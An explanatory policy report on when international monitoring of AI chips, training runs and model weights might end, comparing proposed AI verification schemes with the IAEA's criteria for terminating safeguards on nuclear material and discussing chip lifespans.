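# When monitoring of AI computing power and model weights may end

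## What would be monitored, and what would it mean to stop?

Monitoring AI means continually observing computer chips, training runs, model files or facilities that belong to someone else. Verification means using that observation, along with other evidence such as intelligence reports or insider testimony, to judge whether a party is keeping to a rule. Governments have long done both with nuclear material, through the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). As of December 2026, no international body does either for AI. Several groups of researchers have drafted schemes, mostly for a future agreement between the United States and China, and have worked mainly on how monitoring would begin and what it would detect.

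### Why limits on AI lead to chips

The AI models behind today's chatbots are very large mathematical functions. What a model does depends on its weights, hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that its developers store as files. To set the weights, a computer starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly runs the function on a large amount of data, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This process is called a training run. A convenient measure of its size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). After training, anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, which engineers call inference.

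Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Policy writers often measure computing power in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the usual precision. A single H100 would need some 96 years at full speed without interruption to match that training run, so developers connect thousands of chips in clusters.

More compute improves AI models, and so do better algorithms and data, but algorithms and data are hard to see from outside and easy to copy. Chips, by contrast, are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates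 almost all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed. China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Scher, Abecassis and their two colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants a global halt to the race toward AI far smarter than people. They would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into training it, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

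Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval from inspectors, who may then monitor them. Runs below 10²² FLOP are unrestricted.

### Four things to watch

The chip is the easiest of the four to imagine monitoring. Inspectors can count chips, record their serial numbers and point cameras at them. A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that an owner who extracts the chip's secret key can fake the location. AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, so the obvious way to end monitoring of a chip is to destroy it. The MIRI draft requires a certificate of destruction.

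A training run ends by itself, but doubt about whether the owner declared it honestly can remain. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work on hardware that both sides trust. The owner then shows that too few chip-hours are unexplained to have used them for a forbidden run. Under that approach, monitoring of a run could end once the owner has shown this. It is hard to say when a run is finished, though, because developers go on adjusting models after the main run. The MIRI draft counts that later adjustment, called post-training, as a training run too.

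Weights are harder to monitor than chips. They are easy to copy, and copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector who watches one copy learns nothing about any other. Scher and Thiergart see most promise in strong security that keeps the weights inside a data center, plus close monitoring of the building. This can't contain open-weight models, which anyone can download. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly released, and they concede that nobody can stop people from using those. Monitoring of weights might end because someone shows that every copy is gone, or because so many copies exist that watching a few is pointless. Both are much harder to establish than the destruction of a chip.

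The last object of monitoring is a place, which can be a data center, a chip factory, or the supply chain behind it. Scher and colleagues think that a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, while below 100 chips the search may become quite difficult. Under their draft treaty, monitoring of a chip factory ends if the factory closes or switches to other products and the treaty's inspectorate oversees the change to its satisfaction. Monitoring can also end after a fixed period. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles allowed inspections at former missile production sites for only thirteen years. Monitoring of a whole supply chain has no such natural stopping point while companies keep making AI chips.

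Ending monitoring of one object does not justify ending it for the others. Destroying every chip in a cluster does not delete the model trained on it, and if the model is deleted, the remaining chips could train it again. The MIRI draft focuses on training because its drafters judged that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence just by running. They say that controls on training no longer suffice if a model exists that could do catastrophic harm through inference alone. In that case, a regime could not stop monitoring chips merely because the last large training run was over.

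### Ending monitoring, and things that resemble it

People use "ending" for at least five different changes.

| Change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | Someone with authority decides that a given item, site or regime is no longer subject to monitoring | The closed chip factory in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| Exemption | A rule puts a whole class of things outside monitoring, although they still work | Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents in the same draft |
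| Suspension | Observation stops for a time while the agreement stays in force | Russia's suspension of its part in New START, the last US-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons |
| Raised threshold | The line moves up, and whatever now lies below it drops out | A move of the draft's reporting line from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP |
| Expiry | The agreement runs out, and the duties under it go too | New START, which has since expired |

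To end monitoring of a factory, an inspector must establish something about that factory, whereas an exemption requires only that the thing belong to an exempt class. The MIRI draft gives the reasoning behind one such class. Sixteen H100s, running at a lower precision that doubles their speed and losing half of that speed in practice, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. The drafters accept that someone could pass the reporting threshold undetected, because reaching the ban would take impractically long. They also forbid owners to split a large cluster into exempt pieces or rotate chips among sites, since anyone could otherwise use the exemption to end monitoring of their own chips.

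Thresholds can fall as well as rise. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If that trend continued, then after a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what 10²⁴ achieves now, and sixteen unmonitored chips could do in about a week what currently takes them two years. The draft restricts research on algorithms to prevent this. If the restriction failed, inspectors would have to lower the thresholds and monitor chips that had been exempt. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of how states could enforce AI agreements, preventing violations at known facilities remains tractable as the threshold falls, because inspectors monitor each chip individually, but finding hidden capacity becomes intractable. An exemption may therefore be very hard to reverse.

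Monitoring can continue after chips are switched off. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must power them down, and inspectors then keep checking that they stay off.

That case also shows the need to distinguish monitoring from the restriction it supports. The restriction is the rule, such as a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and monitoring is how others learn whether anyone is breaking it. Under the MIRI draft, a run of 10²³ FLOP is permitted but monitored. The inspectorate may also authorize runs above the limit, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, as long as it oversees them. Monitoring of a chip ends once its destruction is certified, but the ban on large runs still applies to its owner.

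The distinction affects how to read proposals about "exit". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) separates a relaxation condition, which raises the limit on training compute when met, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement permanently. In Finke's scheme, a high enough limit amounts to ending the agreement. That would end the restriction but not necessarily the monitoring, and in some plans monitoring would clearly continue. For example, one of the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their restrictions is a single AI development project under global monitoring, so those restrictions could end only once a new kind of monitoring was running.

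### Why anyone would want an end

Monitoring can expose secrets, cost money and concentrate power, and these burdens continue after the danger that justified them has passed. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, a human inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Useful monitoring therefore has to reach the code, the data or the traffic between chips, which companies and armies guard most closely. Cryptographic techniques could reduce this exposure by letting one party prove the result of a computation without revealing the data behind it, and an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recommends them for a US-China treaty. The Oxford group says they already work on a limited scale for less sensitive computations but would need serious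 investment before they could handle highly sensitive ones. In the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two rivals can sustain a pause in AI development only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize both information and power. Scher and colleagues admit that a state could abuse parts of their own scheme, including the tracking of researchers, but they think an unrestrained race to superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. Even on their view, the case for monitoring weakens as the risk recedes.

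### Where things stand in December 2026

Monitoring arrangements so far are domestic, voluntary or still under discussion. The European Union's AI Act, now in force, places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models and sets rules for how a model may leave that group. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the EU, the United States and China all have laws or initiatives under which developers document and report what their systems can do, but self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

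In the United States, a 2026 executive order introduced voluntary government oversight for 30 days before a model's release. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* traces Washington's change of mood to April, when Anthropic announced that it had built a model, Mythos, that was too destabilizing for cybersecurity to release to the public. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed such laws.

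In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a line for reporting incidents, despite the mutual mistrust described in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, War on the Rocks, 2026), so neither amounts to arms control. In mid-November the incident line was still not operational, and senior officials were relying largely on direct contact, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

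Stronger forms of monitoring are still only proposals. Scher and Thiergart survey ways to locate chips, to show that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and to check that tests of a model are genuine. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, two kinds of external device attached to them, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In the newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper for the Safe AI Forum, Shih, Song and colleagues compare verification by oversight, by technical proof and by infrastructure. They stress that the methods vary in maturity and need further testing. Only the MIRI draft reads like a treaty, with an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China.

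Much less has been written about how any of this would end. Finke writes that the mechanism for weakening or ending an AI agreement "has received little attention", because early work naturally concentrated on the restrictions. Scher and Thiergart do discuss one kind of exit from monitoring, the exclusion of computing facilities that could not support a large training run. But they warn that developers can increasingly spread one run over many sites. Clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips might together complete a run that none could complete alone, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers. MIRI's *Summary* of their study, written for general readers in 2026, does not cover the end of monitoring.

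The MIRI draft treaty includes a destruction certificate for chips, a rule for closed factories, a right for states to withdraw on twelve months' notice, and an unlimited duration. Nuclear safeguards have had written criteria for decades, under which monitoring of a batch of material can stop once it has been consumed or diluted, or has become practicably irrecoverable. The draft has no comparable criteria for model weights. Inspectors may ask for copies of a model during a monitored run and again when it is finished, but none of the fifteen articles specifies when they must stop monitoring it.

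## How does monitoring of nuclear material end?

The written criteria for ending nuclear safeguards go back to the 1960s, and the version that now applies in most countries dates from the early 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons commits countries without such weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. The agency negotiates an agreement with each of them from a common template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 11, safeguards on a quantity of material end once the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, is too dilute for any nuclear activity of concern, or has become "practicably irrecoverable".

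The rule requires a determination by the IAEA. Even if a power company is sure its waste is worthless, it must keep accounting for the material until the agency agrees.

The monitored materials are uranium, plutonium and thorium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium is low-enriched if the share is below 20% and high-enriched if it is 20% or more. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, while bomb designers prefer about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors when uranium absorbs neutrons.

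### Consumption, dilution and irrecoverability

Monitoring is easiest to end when the material has been consumed. A neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus into lighter elements, and no practical process puts it back together. A large power reactor splits roughly three kilograms of uranium and plutonium a day, and its operator calculates the loss and takes it off the inventory. But neutrons also turn some of the remaining uranium into plutonium, which the operator has to add. A fuel rod that has lost most of its uranium-235 can therefore be of more concern than it was when it entered the reactor. The IAEA typically checks material that could go into a bomb without further enrichment or irradiation, such as plutonium, more intensively than other material, according to its *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes* (2025), a guide for people who design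 and run waste plants.

Dilution applies to material that still exists but has no nuclear use left. In one case in the guide, fictional but based on real experience, a power station sends about 200 tonnes of turbine parts abroad for recycling. Fuel pins have broken at the station over the years, so it calculates that the metal carries a trace of uranium, at most about 40 milligrams in the whole shipment. Inspectors could not realistically measure that. After some confusion, the IAEA, the regional authority and the two operators agree that the station will declare the parts as waste and that nobody will process them to recover the uranium.

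Paragraph 11's test for ending safeguards is harder to meet than it may seem. Safeguards continue on weapons-grade uranium that has been diluted with natural uranium until it is fit only for power reactors, because making reactor fuel is still a nuclear activity. People can also reverse dilution. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, most of the escaped material was too scattered to safeguard, but the IAEA warns that safeguards may have to resume when crews gather up the contaminated soil and debris.

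Irrecoverability applies to material that still exists but is too hard to extract. The standard example is waste sealed in glass. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel in acid to extract the uranium and plutonium, and the leftover liquid is intensely radioactive and still holds traces of both. In another of the guide's cases, staff sample this liquid in a tank, and a laboratory works out the ratio of plutonium to curium, an element that gives off neutrons. Staff then mix the liquid with glass-forming powder, melt it, pour it into canisters and weld them shut. An instrument counts the neutrons from each canister, and staff use the count and the laboratory's ratio to calculate how much plutonium is inside without opening it. Once a month the state asks the IAEA to end safeguards on the latest batch. When the agency agrees, staff remove any seals. The canisters are still dangerous and need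 isolation, but nobody manages them as safeguarded material any more.

In practice, dilution and irrecoverability overlap. The IAEA typically accepts three kinds of waste as practicably irrecoverable: material irretrievably lost to the environment, waste bound into a material such as cement or glass, and loose waste containing very little nuclear material. When operators prepare waste to meet this standard, the IAEA generally wants both a low concentration of nuclear material and some degree of binding.

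### Leaving without being used up or lost

Material that is still usable can also leave a country's safeguards if the country exports it. Under paragraphs 12 and 91 of the template, the IAEA ends safeguards under the exporter's agreement when the receiving state takes over responsibility, which happens no later than when the material reaches its destination. The two states arrange the exact moment, and a country that the shipment only passes through does not become responsible. The IAEA records the transfer and any safeguards that apply in the receiving state, so the material usually remains under observation. Supplier countries may add conditions through bilateral agreements.

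Small amounts of nuclear material can be exempt from safeguards. Paragraph 36 covers special uses, such as gram quantities in the sensing parts of instruments, and plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238. Paragraph 37 lets a state request exemption for other material up to a ceiling, which for plutonium and enriched uranium together is one kilogram, with enriched uranium counting for less than its full weight. The ceiling applies to everything exempt in the country at any one time, so a state cannot exempt a large stock by dividing it into small lots. Under paragraph 38, safeguards apply again if someone wants to process exempt material or store it alongside safeguarded material. An exempt radiation shield made of depleted uranium (what is left after enrichment) can also lose its exemption when another country acquires it.

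Under paragraph 13, a state and the IAEA can agree to end safeguards on material going into non-nuclear products such as alloys or ceramics, if they also agree that it is practicably irrecoverable from them.

Paragraph 35 covers material that does not meet the criteria for termination, but that the state considers impracticable or undesirable to recover from residues for the time being. The state and the IAEA then consult about what safeguards to apply. The material usually becomes "retained waste", which the operator removes from its regular inventory but keeps in storage under safeguards. Before anyone processes it, ships it or asks for termination, the operator must return it to the inventory at the same value as before. Some states also keep finished drums in this category until there are enough for one termination request.

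The IAEA has a separate rule for facilities. It lists the equipment that a plant cannot run without, and treats the plant as capable of working from the day that equipment arrives. Even if the owner declares the plant closed, it counts as decommissioned only when the agency has determined that the nuclear material is gone and the essential equipment has been removed or no longer works.

### Why "practicably irrecoverable" needed numbers

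With enough acid, a chemist could extract plutonium from almost anything that contains it, including glass, so the difficulty is in defining "practicably". The IAEA now considers material practicably irrecoverable when producing similar material from scratch would be more economical than recovering it, "at a certain point in time". The time matters because chemists have developed newer separation methods that can recover plutonium from the liquid waste of reprocessing. Some states have also considered separating out long-lived elements to make the waste less toxic, which would make the plutonium easier to recover.

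Mistakes are hard to correct because, in a country that has only the basic safeguards agreement, nobody reports or verifies the material again after termination. A state that wanted plutonium could exploit this in two ways. It could deliberately run its reprocessing plant slightly badly, understate the extra plutonium that ended up in the waste, and extract it later. Or it could run the plant well, overstate the plutonium in the waste, and keep the difference. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, even a small drop in recovery, from 99.99% to 99.9%, would send an extra 7.2 kilograms into the waste.

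The IAEA judges how much nuclear material is a concern by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for high-enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. It is 10 tonnes for natural uranium and 20 tonnes for depleted uranium or thorium. The amounts are larger for materials that need more processing before they can be used in a weapon. Natural uranium, for example, must first be enriched or spend time in a reactor.

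*A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*, by IAEA staff members Fattah and Khlebnikov, proposed criteria before the agency had settled on any. The agency adopted an internal policy in the mid-1990s. *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, by Hogue, Moran and colleagues, some of whom took part in the expert meetings, describes this history. For loose waste, the agency relied on limits that consultants had recommended. For waste bound into a solid, the consultants used an American formula that took cost as a stand-in for effort. The formula was meant to make recovering material from waste at least as unattractive as secretly producing it from uranium ore or diverting similar material from elsewhere.

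In 2016 the IAEA reconvened experts to revise the criteria and cover more kinds of waste. They kept the comparison but made it stricter, saying that recovery from waste should be less desirable than other ways of getting the material. For plutonium and enriched uranium, recovery should take ten times the effort of producing similar material from ore. For natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, equal effort was enough. The experts also wanted the limits to reflect how the waste was treated and whether workers would need heavy shielding. For example, loose waste that has already been washed with strong acid should have a more generous limit, because the acid failed to remove the material that remains.

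A state could get around a concentration limit by spreading a bomb's worth of material across many bags that each stay below it, so for loose waste the IAEA also limits the total amount. The cap is a percentage of the plant's inventory or throughput, a percentage of a significant quantity across the whole country, or both. The agency and the state usually negotiate the values case by case.

Euratom, the European nuclear community, which runs its own safeguards, based its limits more directly on ore. Commission representatives told the 2016 meeting that waste should stay under safeguards unless it contains less uranium than the ores that enter the system. A 1960 regulation sets that limit at 1,000 grams of uranium per tonne. For enriched uranium and plutonium, Euratom scaled the limit according to their significant quantities. If that scaling were strictly proportional, the limit for plutonium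 would be 0.8 grams per tonne. The method is simple, but it ignores the form of the waste, so a block of glass has the same limit as a bag of used gloves.

Euratom has since rewritten its regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), now in force, allows safeguards to end for planned discharges into the environment, for material irrecoverably built into non-nuclear products, for waste with very low concentrations of nuclear material, and for solidified waste with very low concentrations that is already in a disposal site. Its article on termination gives no figure for "very low". Euratom's agreement to end safeguards does not bind the IAEA. According to the explanatory text to the proposal, published by EU Monitor, material stays under IAEA safeguards until it meets the IAEA's own technical criteria.

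### Working out a limit

Hogue and colleagues, from American nuclear laboratories and Texas A&M University, tried to turn the 2016 recommendations into a formula. They began with the effort of getting uranium out of ore at 1,000 grams per tonne, and estimated how much harder or easier recovery from each kind of waste would be. The harder the recovery, the more nuclear material the waste may contain when safeguards end:

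T = c × W × Σ (k × E × H × V)

The sum runs over five processing steps, from opening the container to producing a purified oxide.

- T is the limit, the highest concentration in grams per tonne of waste at which safeguards may end.
- c is a constant that converts effort into concentration.
- W is the weight in kilograms of one significant quantity. For enriched uranium it counts all the uranium, so at 90% enrichment W is 25 ÷ 0.9, or 27.8 kg.
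- k is the share of the total effort that each step takes when the starting material is ore.
- E is the effort of a step for the waste in question, on a scale where ore scores 100.
- H is a multiplier for radiation. It is 1 if people can work in an open room, 5 if they need a sealed glove box, and 20 if they need a hot cell, a heavily shielded room.
- V is the volume that workers have to handle at that step, relative to ore.

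For ore, every E is 100 and every H and V is 1. The five values of k add up to 1, so the sum is 100. W for natural uranium is 10,000 kg. The limit must be 1,000 grams per tonne, so c is 1,000 ÷ (10,000 × 100), or 0.001.

Waste encased in cement differs from ore only in the opening step, because workers have to cut the container and peel it away. This assumes that the waste emits little enough radiation for H to stay at 1 and that the volume does not change.

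| Step | k | E for ore | E for cement | k × E for cement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the container and prepare the contents | 0.05 | 100 | 200 | 10 |
| Crush, grind and mill | 0.35 | 100 | 100 | 35 |
| Dissolve out the nuclear material | 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Separate and purify it | 0.15 | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| Convert it to oxide | 0.20 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | 105 |

For natural uranium the limit is 0.001 × 10,000 × 105, or 1,050 grams per tonne. For uranium enriched to 90% it is 0.001 × 27.8 × 105, or about 3 grams per tonne. By this calculation, cement gives the uranium almost no protection, because a mill that can crush ore can also crush cement.

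Radiation and fire change the sum far more. High-level waste in a ceramic is harder to crush (E is 250 for that step), and its radiation requires a hot cell. The published limits match a sum of 2,770, in which H is 20 for the first four steps and 1 for the last, presumably because the purified product no longer contains the fission products. For combustible waste, the sum drops to about 35, because burning it leaves a tenth of the volume or less to grind, dissolve and purify.

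| Waste | Sum | Limit for 5% enriched uranium (g/t) | Limit for 90% enriched uranium (g/t) | Waste at the limit that holds one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In cement | 105 | 160 | 3 | 9,500 t |
| High-level, in ceramic | 2,770 | 4,160 | 80 | 360 t |
| Loose and combustible | about 35 | 50 | 1 | 29,000 t |

As the last column shows, a state would have to dig up and process 9,500 tonnes of cement waste at the limit, without anyone noticing, to collect enough high-enriched uranium for a bomb. For a given kind of waste, the tonnage is the same for every nuclear material, because W appears in both the limit and the target.

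The structure behind these numbers seems sound, but many of the inputs are judgements. Experts at the four institutions considered how they would recover the material and compared that with working on ore, and Hogue and colleagues call the resulting values "somewhat subjective". They left out the effort of acquiring and installing equipment, reasoning that much of it is common in mining. They assumed the values for H and based the thresholds on what radiation does to an unshielded worker over a four-hour shift. At 1 gray per hour, the worker has a 70% chance of vomiting, and at 10 gray per hour, a 70% chance of total incapacitation. These thresholds account for penetrating radiation but not for the danger of inhaling plutonium.

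The example table also oddly scores ceramic at 250 for crushing, although the experts reported no significant difference in the effort of crushing the various non-metal solids. A score of 100 would lower the limit for plutonium in ceramic from 22 grams per tonne to about 14. The table has a single row for cement, but the IAEA's guide distinguishes between metal fragments set in cement and a plutonium solution stirred into wet cement. Someone can recover the fragments by crushing the block and sieving them out, but would have to dissolve the whole block to recover plutonium added as a solution.

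The formula's biggest gap is that it does not yet include the tenfold margin. Without it, processing 9,500 tonnes of cement waste takes the same effort as processing 10,000 tonnes of ore. But the ore yields ten tonnes of natural uranium that still needs enriching, while the cement yields 28 kilograms of uranium already at 90%, so anyone who could get at the waste would prefer it. Applying the margin would cut the limit from 3 grams per tonne to 0.3 and raise the tonnage to 95,000. Hogue and colleagues present their work as a proposed structure that the IAEA could adopt and refine with better values.

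### Spent fuel that nobody plans to dig up

Ending safeguards is not always worthwhile, because diluting waste until it meets the limit increases its volume. In one of the guide's cases, a plant adjusts the ratio of grout to waste to keep each drum under the agreed concentration, and the extra grout takes up space in a disposal site. The IAEA describes waste management as one of the few areas where safeguards may end at all, but it notes that a country already building a repository under safeguards may find it cheaper to concentrate its waste and bury it there without ending safeguards.

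Monitoring of spent fuel continues even after burial. Several countries intend to place spent fuel in a geological repository, a set of tunnels deep in stable rock, and seal the entrance permanently. Its owners consider it waste, but roughly 1% of its weight is plutonium. That is about 10,000 grams per tonne, some 450 times the limit that Hogue and colleagues calculate for plutonium in ceramic, so a single tonne holds more than a significant quantity. A country could dig a new tunnel to recover the fuel, and the IAEA considers fuel retrievable from every known design of mined repository, whether or not the designers intended it to be.

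Specialists disagreed for years about whether safeguards on buried spent fuel could end. *IAEA safeguards for spent fuel in geologic repositories*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, found no basis for ending them, because spent fuel does not meet the criteria for termination and someone might conceivably recover it for a weapon. The paper instead proposed lighter measures in proportion to the lower risk. According to *International safeguards aspects of spent fuel in permanent geologic repositories*, others thought it impractical to continue safeguards indefinitely. Their objection has some force, because half of any plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, far longer than any treaty has lasted. But the problem also gets worse with time, because the intense radiation that protects spent fuel fades over a few centuries while most of the plutonium remains. Old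 fuel is therefore easier to handle, so H in the formula falls while W does not.

In 1988 the IAEA began a series of meetings on whether safeguards on spent fuel should end once the fuel is in a repository. It decided that they should continue, and its policy has been that the fuel remains subject to safeguards for as long as the safeguards agreement is in force. According to an IAEA report on disposal, safeguards must continue because the material is still a potential target for diversion, and the safeguards arrangements therefore have to fit with the plans for long-term safety.

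The IAEA's 2025 guide still refers to geological repositories under safeguards as a normal destination for waste that cannot qualify for termination of safeguards. *Safeguards Requirements for the Disposal of High Active Waste in Germany* (Dürr, Zeiger and Fritsch, 2025) is based on an IAEA model approach for applying safeguards to the final disposal of spent fuel. Finland's repository was preparing for operation in July 2025, so inspectors have had little practice applying safeguards to final disposal.

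Safeguards can become much lighter without ending. Inspectors verify spent fuel before it goes underground, because they will have little access to it afterwards. They then rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where each item has been and what has happened to it. The IAEA's *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories* identifies this as the main challenge. Once the repository is closed, nobody expects to check individual canisters again. Inspectors would instead watch the site for attempts to get in, using occasional random visits, satellite images and perhaps seismic instruments to detect digging. This costs far less than checking canisters, and it avoids declaring the material irrecoverable when it is not.

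### Why the criteria work for matter

All of this depends partly on the fact that matter does not vanish. Outside a reactor, what a plant held at the start of the year, plus what arrived, minus what left, should equal what it holds at the end. When a plant reports that two kilograms of plutonium went into the waste, inspectors can compare the figure with the rest of its records. The sums never balance exactly, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to the insides of pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure. But a large loss has to appear as either a gap in the accounts or a false entry that inspectors have a chance of catching. Similarly, an operator who claims that uranium was consumed has to show the energy that its fission released.

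Limits in grams per tonne are useful only because inspectors can measure nuclear material. The material gives off radiation that identifies it, and laboratories can determine its composition from a small sample. Two hostile governments can each measure the concentration in a drum and should get roughly the same answer. But once an operator has stirred uranium into concrete or glass, detecting it can be very difficult, so the IAEA looks at what went into the mixture.

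How attractive it is to recover plutonium from glass also depends on how difficult the other routes are. Those routes are expensive, slow and mostly under observation. A state that wants fresh plutonium needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and one that wants high-enriched uranium needs ore and enrichment machines. If any of these became cheap and easy to hide, waste would be less attractive by comparison and its limits could rise, but the safeguards system as a whole would be much weaker.

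Finally, nobody can copy plutonium. When an inspector verifies eight kilograms of it in a row of glass canisters, the state cannot also have those eight kilograms somewhere else. The state may have other plutonium, but it had to make that separately, using more fuel and reactor time and risking detection again. So the IAEA can settle the status of one batch by examining that batch, which would be impossible if the state could have duplicated it beforehand.

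## Can computing power be used up?

Safeguards on uranium can end once a reactor has split it, because the atoms no longer exist. An arithmetic operation is also over once a chip has performed it, but the chip can go on to perform more, and the result remains in the model's weights.

In this respect a chip is more like an enrichment centrifuge than like fuel. The work a centrifuge does to separate uranium can't be recovered, but the machine and the enriched uranium remain, so nuclear inspectors monitor both. The IAEA's test for closed plants, that the essential equipment is gone or no longer works, therefore suits chips better than the consumption criterion does. A consumption rule for computing would have to specify whether computing power counts as consumed when a declared training run finishes, when the chip wears out, or when someone destroys the chip.

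### Finished runs

Inspectors could complete their accounting of a finished run by checking that the declared work used nearly all of a data center's chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total with sensors outside the chips that record power use and similar signals. This is much like the material balance at a plutonium plant, except that inspectors would count operations instead of grams of plutonium.

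Baker and colleagues think these rough estimates would suit rules under which a small share of undeclared computing matters little. Under the limits that MIRI's researchers propose, it would matter a great deal. Running at full capacity for 30 days, 100,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One percent of that is 2.6 × 10²⁴, more than twice the threshold of the proposed ban, so inspectors who could account for 99% of the computing at such a site still could not rule out a forbidden run. At a site with 1,000 H100s, one percent of a month's computing is only 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, so the same precision would be enough to enforce the ban.

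Accounting for all the chip-hours used to train a model does not rule out further training, because someone who has the weights can resume work on it years later, on other chips. Both versions of MIRI's draft treaty ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. One version is the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues, and the other is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The website version counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training.

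The one way to make computing power run out is to have the chip enforce a limit on its own use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of how chips could help enforce rules, discusses meters built into the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its FLOP, memory accesses and power use. Designers could add logic that stops the chip when it reaches a maximum set by a licence, so that its owner could use up a fixed allowance. But the chip would work again as soon as someone renewed the licence or broke the lock, so inspectors would still have to monitor it. The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable but cautious state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared.

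### Worn-out chips

Chips eventually fail, but it is unclear how quickly. In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), the data scientist David Bader puts the failure rate at about 9% a year, compared with roughly 5% for ordinary processors. At a constant 9%, about 62% of a batch would still work after five years and 39% after ten. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* examines Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of the chips in its best-cooled section survived three years, compared with 75% at Bader's rate. Newer chips draw more power, which may explain part of the gap. Some of the failures behind Bader's figure may also have been repairable.

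Operators usually retire chips before they break. Titan could have kept working, but its operators preferred to spend the money and maintenance effort on its successor. A rule that ended monitoring when a chip became obsolete would therefore mostly release chips that still work, and its definition of "obsolete" would have to keep changing with the market.

The market for older AI chips has changed quickly in the past year. In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that the resale market was too thin to support the five or six years over which companies write off their chips. The cost of renting an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2, and each new generation did more work for the same electricity. But by August 2026 the cost had risen to nearly $3 an hour, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report based on figures from the market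 tracker Silicon Data. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that the cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100 chips, a model from 2020, on a contract that runs into 2029. Older chips stay in use partly because older data centers can't supply the power or cooling that the newest racks need.

The longest estimates come from people who sell or rent out chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now talks of eight years or more, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPU per l'AI, Huang e Musk*. Rental prices are better evidence because customers are paying them, but a fall in demand for AI could reverse them again.

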